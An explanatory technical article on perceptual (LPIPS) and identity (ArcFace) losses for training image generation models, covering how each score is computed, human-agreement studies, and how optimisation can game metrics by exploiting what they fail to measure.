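# Training image generation models on perceptual and identity losses such as LPIPS and ArcFace, and the risk of metric gaming

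## Why image models are trained on perceptual and identity scores

An image generation model is a neural network that produces a picture from an input such as a text prompt, a small or damaged photograph, a compressed file or a portrait. Training it requires a quality score for each output, and since people can't rate millions of pictures by hand, developers compute the score with a formula or a second neural network. Two networks are widely used for this, LPIPS and ArcFace. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look, with lower values meaning they look more alike. ArcFace is a face recognition network that turns a face into a vector (a list of numbers). Photos of the same person give similar vectors, so the similarity between two vectors can serve as a score for likeness. Both scores are substitutes for human judgement, and a model can improve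 either of them without making a better picture.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A *loss* is a single number that is larger when the network's output is worse. The *gradient* of the loss measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Training computes the loss on a few examples, uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers' intentions affect these steps only through the loss and the examples.

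A *reference image* is the known correct output for an example. To train a network that enlarges pictures, a developer shrinks a sharp photograph, feeds in the small version and keeps the original as the reference. Full-reference metrics, such as LPIPS, compare the output with the reference image, while no-reference metrics use only the output.

A *feature* is a number that a network computes on the way to its answer. A network trained to name the objects in photographs produces a large grid of features at every layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to bigger patterns. A *perceptual loss* compares two images by these features instead of their pixels.

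An *autoencoder* has an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from it. According to *iFSQ* (2026), the encoder typically shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 or 16. A *diffusion model* is trained on images with a known amount of random noise added. It predicts the noise, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. According to the survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), most current diffusion models work on latents rather than pixels, which takes much less computation. The decoder of an autoencoder then produces the final pixels, so any fault in the decoder's training shows up in every image the diffusion model makes.

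A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's loss, called the adversarial loss, falls when the discriminator classifies the generated images as real. Zhu (2025) points out in the university lecture *Perceptual Loss, GANs (part I)* that for the generator this is much like a perceptual loss, since in both cases a second network computes the number to be lowered. However, the discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes, whereas the network behind a perceptual loss normally stays fixed.

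### Why pixel error gives blur

When a reference image is available, the obvious loss is the mean squared difference between its pixels and those of the generated image. This loss works poorly for details that the input doesn't determine.

Suppose a pixel at the edge of a strand of hair is black (0) in half of the photographs that would fit the input and white (1) in the other half. A model that outputs 1 is right half of the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An output of 0 has the same expected error. An output of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. For any output *g*, the expected error is 0.5*g*² + 0.5(1 − *g*)², which is lowest at *g* = 0.5. Training on squared error therefore drives the pixel to grey, a value it has in none of the possible photographs. When this happens at every uncertain pixel,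 the image is blurred.

Taking absolute differences instead of squares (the L1 loss) only partly helps. For this pixel, every output from 0 to 1 has the same expected absolute error, 0.5, so the loss pushes the model neither towards grey nor away from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* that L1 also tends to give over-smoothed pictures in practice.

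Pixel error is also a poor measure of how similar two finished pictures look. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of black and white zebra stripes. If the stripes are shifted sideways by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong, although the picture looks the same. A plain grey rectangle looks nothing like the original but has half the Euclidean error of the shifted stripes.

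### From pixels to features

Dosovitskiy and Brox proposed measuring the distance between features. They reasoned that the exact position of fine detail hardly matters to a viewer, while its presence and general distribution matter a lot, and that the features of an image-classifying network behave in roughly this way. Small shifts and deformations barely change the features, but a loss of sharp edges or texture does. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders on small photographs with different losses. The one trained on squared pixel error had a reconstruction error of 15.3%, on a scale where a randomly picked image would get 100%. The one trained with features from AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a higher error of 21.5%, but its pictures kept more texture and looked natural where the others were blurred.

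Matching features alone was not enough, because a feature vector holds less information than the image it came from. For each natural image there are many unnatural ones with the same features, and a model trained only to lower the feature distance may well produce one of those. The usual symptom is a fine, high-frequency pattern over the picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore added an adversarial loss to keep the outputs looking like real photographs and a pixel loss to keep training stable. Many later recipes combine the same three losses.

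A month later, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) made a cleaner comparison in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*. They trained networks to enlarge photographs four and eight times, some on pixel error and some on the distance between features of VGG-16, another image classifier, whose weights stayed fixed. The architecture, data and training procedure were the same, so any difference in the pictures came from the loss. The feature loss gave sharper edges and finer detail, including individual eyelashes. It also left a slight cross-hatch pattern, visible under magnification, and lowered the PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is pixel error converted to a scale where higher is better).

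The researchers made that first comparison by eye. Two years later, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) provided a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. Deep features matched these judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The paper then calibrated the features on the judgements to produce LPIPS.

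### Why faces need a loss of their own

A loss that averages error over pixels or patches can be lower for a stranger in the right light than for the right person in different light. A face may fill only a small part of an image. A face of 100 by 100 pixels, for example, takes up less than 4% of a 512 by 512 image. Moving the eyes slightly closer together and narrowing the nose therefore barely changes the average pixel error, but anyone who knows the person will see a stranger. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel without changing who the person is. *IdentiFace* (2026), which describes a system for generating suspects' faces in criminal investigations, adds a separate identity loss for much the same reason, since the ordinary training loss is meant for image generation in general and isn't specific to identity.

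Often there is also no reference image to compare the output with. Face swapping puts one person's face on a photograph of someone else, and normally no photograph of the correct result exists. An identity loss needs only a picture of the person whose face is being added. A fixed recogniser such as ArcFace turns that picture and the output into vectors, called embeddings, and the loss is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes this as the standard objective in the field.

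### Where these losses are in use

Image autoencoders are routinely trained with a perceptual loss. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes one trained with L1 at weight 1.0 and LPIPS at weight 0.1. Its average LPIPS on about 178,000 images was 0.0713, compared with 0.0855 for the autoencoder of Emu3.5, an earlier model, and its PSNR was 3.49 decibels higher. Emu3.5's autoencoder scored slightly better on two no-reference metrics, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA.

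Super-resolution (enlarging a picture and filling in the missing detail) still follows the pattern of 2016. Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, train on L1, LPIPS and an adversarial loss. They point out that LPIPS, too, pulls the output towards one reference, even where the input has lost the detail and many other answers would be equally valid. LPIPS therefore doesn't remove the averaging problem, whereas the adversarial loss allows any realistic texture. In the related task of restoring dark photographs, *Dark-Zero* (2026) combines L1, SSIM and LPIPS, and gives LPIPS twice the weight of L1. But *TUDSR* (2026), also on super-resolution, reports that LPIPS can introduce artifacts and replaces it with DISTS, which compares feature statistics and better tolerates small shifts.

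Companies that compress images have a direct commercial reason to prioritize how an image looks over pixel accuracy. In *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe an image format they built at Apple. Its training loss includes squared pixel error, LPIPS, a multi-scale version of SSIM and an adversarial loss, with extra terms for text and for the seams between image tiles. In their user studies, the format needed between a third and a half as much data as conventional formats such as AV1 for the same perceived quality. They mix several losses partly to keep the model from exploiting the weaknesses of any single one, a form of the metric gaming that later sections discuss.

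More recently, developers have used perceptual losses to train few-step generators. An ordinary diffusion model runs its network tens of times per picture, and developers want to reduce this to a handful of runs or one. Each step must then resolve a lot of uncertainty at once, which leads to blur when the model is trained with squared error. *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (2026) compares the model's predictions with the training images by perceptual features and gets sharp pictures in 4 to 8 steps, while the same model trained on pixels or latents stays prone to blur. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) adds a perceptual loss to a model that outputs pixels in a single step. This is easy to do because the model produces a finished image at every training step, which the loss can score without a decoder.

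For face swapping, Shchekotov and colleagues use an ArcFace identity loss, which they note yields unrealistic images on its own. They add an adversarial loss and separate losses for pose, expression and background. When a correct output image exists, they also use LPIPS, which worked better for them than L1. Personalised portraits, where a model places a given person in a new scene, also rely on identity scores. *AnyPhoto* (2026) adds an ArcFace loss to the usual training loss of a model that handles several people in one picture. It also describes a shortcut called copy-paste, in which a model whose reference face always comes from the target image learns to paste that face in, producing stiff, unnatural results.

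### What metric gaming is

*Metric gaming*, also called reward hacking or metric leakage in some papers, means improving a score by exploiting what it fails to measure, without improving what it stands for. It requires no intent. Gradient descent changes the model in whatever way lowers the loss, so if a faint pattern lowers it more easily than a better picture does, the model will learn the pattern. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

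Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, showed the effect with no generator involved at all. They took 17 full-reference metrics and a photograph, started from a JPEG-compressed copy of it, and adjusted the pixels step by step so that the metric rated the copy as ever closer to the original. Every metric ended with a substantially better score. A few of them, DISTS among them, led back to the original photograph. Many of the others led to a picture that looked worse than the JPEG they had started from, often with artifacts peculiar to that metric. The explanation is the one Dosovitskiy and Brox had given for features: these metrics discard information, so very different pictures can get the same excellent score. (LPIPS did well enough to pass this screening and went on to the next round of tests.)

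Metric gaming is different from a score being inaccurate from the start. PSNR rates the grey rectangle above the shifted stripes whether or not anyone has trained a model on it, and blur from pixel error is the same kind of fault. Comparing the score with people's judgements of ordinary images will expose such a fault, but it may not expose gaming. A metric may agree well with people on a test set and still fail on the images a model produces during training, because training keeps pushing the model towards images that the metric scores too highly.

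A real trade-off between two aims looks similar to metric gaming, since in both cases one score gets worse as another gets better. Super-resolution has a well-known trade-off between staying faithful to the original and looking sharp. *MSW* (2026), a paper on measuring distances between sets of images, explains that a network trained on pixel error produces faithful but blurry pictures. Further training with an adversarial loss makes them sharper and, as a set, more like real photographs, but less accurate pixel by pixel. The model of Lei and colleagues has an average PSNR of 24.08 decibels, about 1.5 below that of an older model, Real-HAT-GAN. But when people saw the two outputs side by side, together with the input and the original, 163 votes went to the newer model and 26 to the older, with 26 ties. If the newer model had been gaming its perceptual loss, its PSNR could have dropped by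 the same amount without gaining it any votes.

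## How LPIPS and ArcFace compute a score

LPIPS and ArcFace both pass two images through a neural network with fixed weights and measure how far apart the resulting features are. LPIPS compares features from several layers of an image classifier, position by position. ArcFace computes one embedding for each whole face and measures the angle between the two. Both methods discard some of the information in the image, so a model trained on the score can change that information without affecting the score.

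### LPIPS step by step

LPIPS starts from a network already trained to classify photographs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* offers a choice of AlexNet, VGG and the much smaller SqueezeNet. The reference and the output go through the same network separately, and LPIPS takes the features from several layers. In AlexNet it uses five layers, with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels. A channel is one kind of feature, such as the response to edges in a certain direction, computed at every point of a grid laid over the image. Each grid point in the first layer therefore has a list of 64 numbers, and each point in the second layer has a list of 192.

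At each layer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Divide the list of features at each grid point by its length, so that it becomes a vector of length one.
2. Subtract the output's vector from the reference's vector at the same grid point.
3. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all grid points.

The LPIPS score is the sum of these averages over the layers:

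$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left( \hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,ij} \right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the reference and $x_0$ is the output. The vectors $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,ij}$ are their normalised features at row $i$ and column $j$ of layer $l$, which has a grid of $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns. The list $w_l$ contains the channel weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel.

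In a layer with only two channels, both with weight 1, the reference might have the features (3, 4) at one grid point and the output (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so they normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and their squares add up to a distance of 0.08 at this point. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and 0.08 is twice 1 − 0.96. The same relation holds for any two vectors of length 1, which is why LPIPS with all weights set to 1 amounts to a cosine distance.

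Suppose the output has the features (6, 8) instead. Their length is 10, so they normalise to (0.6, 0.8), the same as the reference, and the distance is zero. Normalising removes the overall strength of the features at a point, so the distance at this layer depends only on their proportions. The distance at another layer may still be above zero, in which case the whole score will be too.

Because step 4 takes an average, LPIPS gives small areas as little weight as pixel error does. If the distance is 0.08 at 1% of the grid points and zero everywhere else, the layer adds only 0.0008 to the score.

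### The human judgements behind the weights

The LPIPS researchers chose the channel weights to match human judgements, which they collected in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). In the main test, people saw a reference patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and took about three seconds to pick the version closer to the reference. The dataset holds 484,000 of these choices, made by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers used small patches to get judgements of low-level appearance, because with whole photographs people might have compared what the pictures showed.

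Some of the distortions were traditional, such as noise, blur, shifts, colour changes and JPEG compression. Others came from 96 small networks that the researchers trained briefly, with varying designs and losses, to produce the sort of faults that neural networks leave in images. The researchers kept a separate part of the dataset for testing. It holds the outputs of real algorithms for super-resolution, video deblurring, colourisation and frame interpolation (making new video frames between existing ones).

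To learn the weights, the researchers computed the LPIPS distance from the reference to each of the two distorted patches. A small extra network, used only during training, predicted from the two distances which patch people would choose. Training adjusted the channel weights and the extra network to bring the predictions closer to people's actual choices, while the classifier stayed fixed.

LPIPS training resets any negative weight to zero so that a bigger difference in a feature never makes two images count as more alike. About half of the 1,152 weights for AlexNet are zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% in the fifth. LPIPS with AlexNet therefore drops most of the first layer's channels from the comparison, although they still affect the lengths that step 1 divides by.

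People have to decide for themselves what "closer" means when they judge which patch is closer, so the researchers ran a second test with a definite right answer. People saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the patches were the same. A good metric should give the smallest distances to the pairs that people mistake for identical. Metrics that did well on one test generally did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

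### How well LPIPS agrees with people

The table shows the percentage of individual human choices on BAPPS that each score agreed with. Random guessing would get 50%. The last column averages six test sets, two with artificial distortions and four with the outputs of real algorithms.

| Score | Artificial distortions | Real algorithms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
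| Pixel error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network, equal weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, learned weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| VGG, equal weights | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| VGG, learned weights | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| SqueezeNet, equal weights | 78.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| SqueezeNet, learned weights | 79.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |

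The 73.9% "human ceiling" is the score of a typical person, so a metric that always picked the majority's choice could in principle exceed it. If four out of five people prefer patch A, a metric that picks A agrees with 80% of them. A person drawn from the same population picks A only 80% of the time, and so agrees with others at a rate of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

AlexNet with learned weights on its features closes about 60% of the gap between pixel error and a person in predicting human judgments of image similarity. Switching from pixels to the classifier's features adds 5.7 points, and learning the weights adds another 0.9. An untrained network scores barely above pixel error, so the features have to come from training.

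The researchers also tried fine-tuning the whole network on the human choices instead of learning only the channel weights. The fine-tuned VGG scored 81.4% on artificial distortions, almost the human score. On the outputs of real algorithms it scored 64.0%, no better than with learned weights alone, and AlexNet fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. The improvement was limited to the kinds of distortion in the training data, so the usual form of LPIPS leaves the classifier unchanged.

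Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, checked these results by rerunning the AlexNet version of LPIPS on BAPPS, and got 69.5%. They also used it to rank the entries in a 2020 image compression contest, where people had compared larger pictures. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.85, where −1 would be perfect because a lower LPIPS is better. The correlation for PSNR was −0.14, where +1 would be perfect.

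LPIPS doesn't always beat pixel error, however. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested the VGG version on older collections of distorted photographs with human ratings. On the LIVE collection, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.93, against 0.87 for PSNR, a measure of pixel error. On TID2013, it was 0.67, slightly below PSNR's 0.69.

### AlexNet for scoring, VGG for training

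The instructions for the LPIPS code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces under the title *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, recommend AlexNet, the default, for scoring finished images because it is the fastest network and has the "best forward scores". For optimisation, which means training a model or adjusting an image to lower the score, they suggest VGG because it is closer to the traditional perceptual loss.

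The main reason to use AlexNet is speed. In the table, it scores 0.6 points higher than VGG overall and 1.2 points higher on real algorithms, and SqueezeNet scores slightly higher than both overall. VGG offers continuity with earlier work. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei used VGG features in a loss in 2016, and Ding and colleagues describe the VGG version of LPIPS as a generalisation of that loss from one stage of the network to several. The instructions cite no experiment in which VGG made a better training loss.

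Another possible reason is how far the filters move at each step. The filters in AlexNet's first layer move across the image four pixels at a time. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) points out that such large steps sample the image too coarsely and cause aliasing, the effect that produces false patterns in photographs of fine stripes. VGG's filters move one pixel at a time, which plausibly gives a more even gradient across neighbouring pixels.

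A newer, more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better basis for LPIPS. The original LPIPS paper found that networks with better features for classification tended to agree more closely with human judgments of image similarity. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which better classifiers could agree less closely with those judgments.

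A published LPIPS value means little without the name of the network, because each network has its own layers and weights, and so its own scale. According to the instructions, users should also state the version of the code. The code expects RGB images with values from −1 to 1. If the values run from 0 to 1 and aren't rescaled, the code will still run but return the wrong score.

### Small shifts and texture in LPIPS

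People often describe LPIPS as insensitive to small shifts and to the exact detail of textures. Both descriptions are only partly true.

Ghildyal and Liu showed 30 participants a picture next to a copy shifted by a few pixels. The participants called the two pictures the same in 81% of cases when the shift was one pixel and 93% when there was no shift. The researchers then shifted both distorted pictures in each BAPPS triplet by one pixel, left the reference in place and counted how often a metric reversed its ranking of which picture was closer. On patches of 64 by 64 pixels, pixel error did so in 12.3% of cases and LPIPS with AlexNet in 6.8%. On patches of 256 by 256 pixels, the rates were 3.6% and 2.8%, a small advantage for LPIPS that grew with the size of the shift. At three pixels, the rates were 10.8% and 3.8%.

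Ding and colleagues tested larger movements by slightly shifting, rotating or enlarging the reference photographs in LIVE. With a shift of 5% of the width, the rank correlation between PSNR and the human ratings dropped to 0.16, while LPIPS stayed at 0.81. LPIPS is the better choice when two images don't line up exactly, but its tolerance doesn't match human vision. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) measured how far an image can move, turn, or change in size or lighting before people notice, and none of the leading metrics it tested had similar thresholds.

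LPIPS is less reliable on texture, because it compares features at the same grid point in both images. If a model draws a convincing lawn with each blade of grass in a new place, the features at most points differ. Ding and colleagues compare a patch of grass with a heavily JPEG-compressed copy of it and with a clean picture of another part of the same lawn. People find the clean picture closer to the original, but LPIPS scores the compressed copy as closer. On a set of textures that people had ranked by similarity, LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human rankings. DISTS, which the same researchers designed to score two samples of the same texture as similar, reached 0.91. LPIPS penalises small changes in fine detail less than pixel error does, but it still penalises a model for putting plausible detail in different places from the reference.

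### From a photograph to a face embedding

Before the ArcFace network runs, a separate program called a face detector finds the face and marks five points on it, which *ActGAN* (2020) lists as the eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Alignment then rotates, resizes and moves the picture so that these points land as nearly as possible on fixed positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) then crops the face to 112 by 112 pixels and passes it through a network of 50 or 100 layers, which outputs an embedding of 512 numbers. Dividing the embedding by its length gives a vector of length one, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors.

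If the detector finds no face in a picture, the picture has no embedding and gets no score. The average over the remaining pictures can then be high even if the model often fails to draw a face. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) therefore reports the share of pictures with a detectable face alongside the average similarity.

ArcFace is strictly the name of a training loss, and many networks have been trained with it. *NAMESAKES* (2026) uses a 50-layer network trained on the face collection WebFace600K, while Deng and colleagues trained their main network on another collection, MS1MV2. Different networks can give the same two photographs different similarity scores, so a threshold or target value for one network may not suit another.

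### The angular margin

Deng and colleagues trained the network to identify the people in MS1MV2, a dataset of 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, or about 68 per person. During training, the network has an extra final layer that holds one vector for each person, the centre for that person's photographs. For each photograph, training compares the embedding with all the centres and adjusts the network to make the angle to the right centre smaller than the angles to the others.

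An ordinary classification loss becomes very small as soon as the right centre is clearly the closest. That is enough to name the people in the training set, but a face recogniser also has to distinguish people it has never seen, so photographs of one person should lie close together and far from everyone else's. Deng and colleagues therefore made the task harder by adding a fixed angle, the margin, to the angle between the photograph and the right centre. The loss for one photograph is

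$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_{y}+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_{y}+m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle to the centre of the right person, $\theta_j$ is the angle to the centre of person $j$, $m$ is the margin and $s$ is a scaling factor. The usual constants are $m$ = 0.5 radians, which is about 28.6 degrees, and $s$ = 64.

Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from the right centre, a cosine of 0.77. With the margin, the angle counts as 68.6 degrees and the cosine as 0.36. Suppose also that there is only one other person, whose centre lies 70 degrees from the photograph, a cosine of 0.34. Without the margin, the scaled values are 49.0 for the right person and 21.9 for the other. The loss is then about 0.000000000002, so the photograph has practically no effect on training. With the margin, the right person's value drops to 23.3, only slightly above 21.9. The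 loss is then about 0.22, so training continues to pull the photograph towards the right centre.

Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect by training the same network on a smaller collection with and without it. The average angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre of all embeddings of the same person was 50.5 degrees without the margin and 38.5 degrees with it. The average angle between each person's centre and the nearest other centre was 59.2 degrees without the margin and 65.8 degrees with it.

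After training, developers discard the final layer with its centres and keep only the part that produces the embedding. The similarity score does not include the margin, so two photographs whose embeddings are 40 degrees apart get a cosine of 0.77.

### The identity loss

Written as a formula, the identity loss is

$$L_{\text{id}} = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{x}),\, E(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the generated face, $x$ is a photograph of the person $\hat{x}$ should show, and $E$ is the recogniser. The loss is 0.23 when the two embeddings are 40 degrees apart and 1 when they are at right angles. *ActGAN* uses the squared distance between the embeddings instead. For embeddings of length one, this is twice the identity loss, the same relation as in the LPIPS example above.

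*Face Swapping as A Simple Arithmetic Operation* (2022) keeps ArcFace fixed while the rest of the system is trained. If ArcFace were trained too, it could bring the loss to zero by giving every face the same embedding. *Adversarial Identity Injection for Semantic Face Image Synthesis* (2024) also gives the person's embedding to the generator as an input. The identity loss forces the generator to use this input, because the generated face must have the same embedding.

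A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, not to 60% likeness, and its meaning depends on how the network arranges faces. Users usually compare the number with a threshold above which two photographs count as the same person. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged portraits, uses 0.6 and calls it conventional. But Deng and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on the photographs, because differences in pose and age widen the angle between pictures of the same person.

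### What a face embedding leaves out

The training task determines what the embedding ignores. Training photographs of one person differ in pose, lighting, expression, make-up and camera quality but share a label. If part of the embedding varies with these things, it moves some photographs away from that person's centre and raises the loss, so training suppresses it. Recording whether a face is smiling or whether the light on it looks natural does not lower the loss.

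Preprocessing removes some information before the network runs. Alignment removes the position, size and sideways tilt of the head, and the crop removes most of the background and body. Reducing the crop to 112 by 112 pixels removes fine skin texture. If a face is 500 pixels wide in the original image, each pixel of the crop covers about 20 original pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or fine hairs.

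The network's tolerance is incomplete, though. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, Deng and colleagues' network was right 99.8% of the time. It was right 95.5% of the time on a version with larger age differences and 92.1% on a version with larger differences in pose. (Individual people scored 97.3%, 82.3% and 81.2% on the same tests.) A generated face may therefore get a higher identity score simply because it has the same pose as the reference photograph.

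### Injective and surjective feature maps

A feature map, in the mathematical sense, is the rule that turns an image into features. It is *injective* if different images always give different features. With an injective map, a suitable distance between the features is zero only when the two images are identical. If the map is not injective, different images can have the same features and get the same score as identical images.

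Papers on image quality often call non-injective maps *surjective*. The word usually means there that the map discards information, so many images lead to the same result. For example, converting a colour photograph to black and white turns many colours into the same grey. In mathematics, a surjective map reaches every possible output, and it can also be injective.

ArcFace maps many different crops to almost the same embedding, because an aligned crop has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 colour values and the embedding has only 512 numbers. This is intentional, since all photographs of one person should ideally give the same vector. But images that no camera would produce can also give nearly the same vector, and the identity loss does not distinguish them from real photographs.

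LPIPS keeps much more information, but nothing guarantees that it keeps all of it. According to Ding and colleagues, VGG discards information at every stage. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) note in *E-LPIPS* that LPIPS never compares the input pixels directly. Ding and colleagues made DISTS injective by including the image itself as an extra layer of features. In a recovery test like the one with the JPEG copy, but starting from random noise, DISTS recovered the original photograph. LPIPS recovered most of the structure but left visible artifacts, and two metrics with surjective maps failed completely.

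Even an injective map may respond very little to some changes. Kettunen and colleagues measured how much LPIPS rises under different small changes to an image, all of the same total size in pixel values. On 64 by 64 pixel images, the change that affected LPIPS most raised it about 112 million times as much as the change that affected it least. A model trained on LPIPS therefore gets almost no correction for errors that barely affect the score, whether or not the map is strictly injective.

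## Choosing a loss: accurate judges and useful training targets

The metric that agrees best with human ratings is often a poor choice of training loss. Researchers test metrics on rated images, mostly photographs with added noise, blur or compression, and a model in training may produce faults that none of these images contain.

### Recovering a known photograph

The simplest way to test a metric as a loss is to optimise an image directly, without a generation model. Ding and colleagues did this by adjusting a JPEG copy of a photograph to improve its score on each of 17 metrics, and they often ended with a worse picture. This recovery test is easier than real training because a perfect answer exists and nothing prevents the optimiser from reaching it.

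The researchers also started from pure noise. With DISTS, MS-SSIM (the multi-scale version of SSIM) and two other metrics with injective maps, the optimisation still recovered the photograph. Metrics that discard information did worse from noise than from the JPEG, which already has roughly the right brightness in each area. GMSD, for example, compares only gradients, meaning the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Darkening every pixel by the same amount doesn't affect those changes, so GMSD doesn't penalise the error in brightness.

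Ding and colleagues used the results to choose 11 metrics for a larger experiment, dropping those that had failed badly or closely resembled another metric. They kept GMSD despite its trouble with noise.

### Eleven losses on four tasks

The larger experiment covered four tasks: removing heavy noise, sharpening blurred photographs, enlarging pictures fourfold, and compressing them to at most 0.25 bits per pixel, about 1% of their uncompressed size. Ding and colleagues trained one network for each metric and task, 44 in all, on 4,744 photographs. They trained each network first on mean absolute error (L1 loss) and then on its own metric.

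Before asking people about the pictures, the researchers checked that the training had worked by testing whether each network scored better on its own metric than the networks trained on the other ten. This held in 43 of the 44 cases, so any bad pictures were almost certainly caused by the metric.

Twenty-five people then compared the outputs for 20 test photographs. They saw two outputs beside the original and picked the better one, with no time limit and the option to zoom in. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs.

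The researchers converted these choices into a score for each loss with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer an output with score $a$ to one with score $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A one-point lead therefore means that people prefer the higher-scoring loss about 73% of the time. The table gives these scores for each task. Its second column gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on the TID2013 collection.

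| Loss | Agreement with ratings | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| Absolute error | – | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| MAD | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| NLPD | 0.81 | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
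| CW-SSIM | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| VIF | 0.65 | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| VSI | 0.89 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
| GMSD | 0.82 | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

This is strong evidence for LPIPS as a loss. By the formula, people would prefer the output of a network trained on LPIPS to that of one trained on absolute error about 95% of the time in deblurring, 70% in super-resolution and 69% in compression. These figures are approximate because the scores are averages over 20 photographs. Within each task, the networks had the same design and training data, and people judged the output. DISTS did slightly better than LPIPS on all three tasks, but its lead was statistically significant only in super-resolution.

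For denoising, by contrast, MS-SSIM and absolute error had the highest scores, although the top seven losses were close together and people would still choose LPIPS over absolute error about 45% of the time. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of the task. Deblurring, super-resolution and compression require a network to restore detail that the input has lost, while denoising requires it to separate detail from noise, and a loss that favours smooth pictures helps it do so.

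### Why good judges made poor losses

VSI agrees best with the TID2013 ratings, but as a loss it did worse than absolute error on every task, as did FSIM, GMSD, NLPD, VIF and CW-SSIM. LPIPS has the second-lowest agreement in the table but was the second-best loss on three tasks. Across the ten metrics with an agreement figure, the rank correlation between agreement and score as a loss is −0.02 for super-resolution, −0.03 for compression, −0.27 for denoising and −0.41 for deblurring. With only ten metrics, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero, but they don't support choosing a loss by its agreement with ratings.

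The faults in the pictures help to explain this. FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ringing (false lines alongside edges). All three depend heavily on gradients, and a network can match the gradient statistics with ripples that aren't in the original. Another weakness of GMSD is that its score is the standard deviation of the errors across the picture, so a large error that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score of zero.

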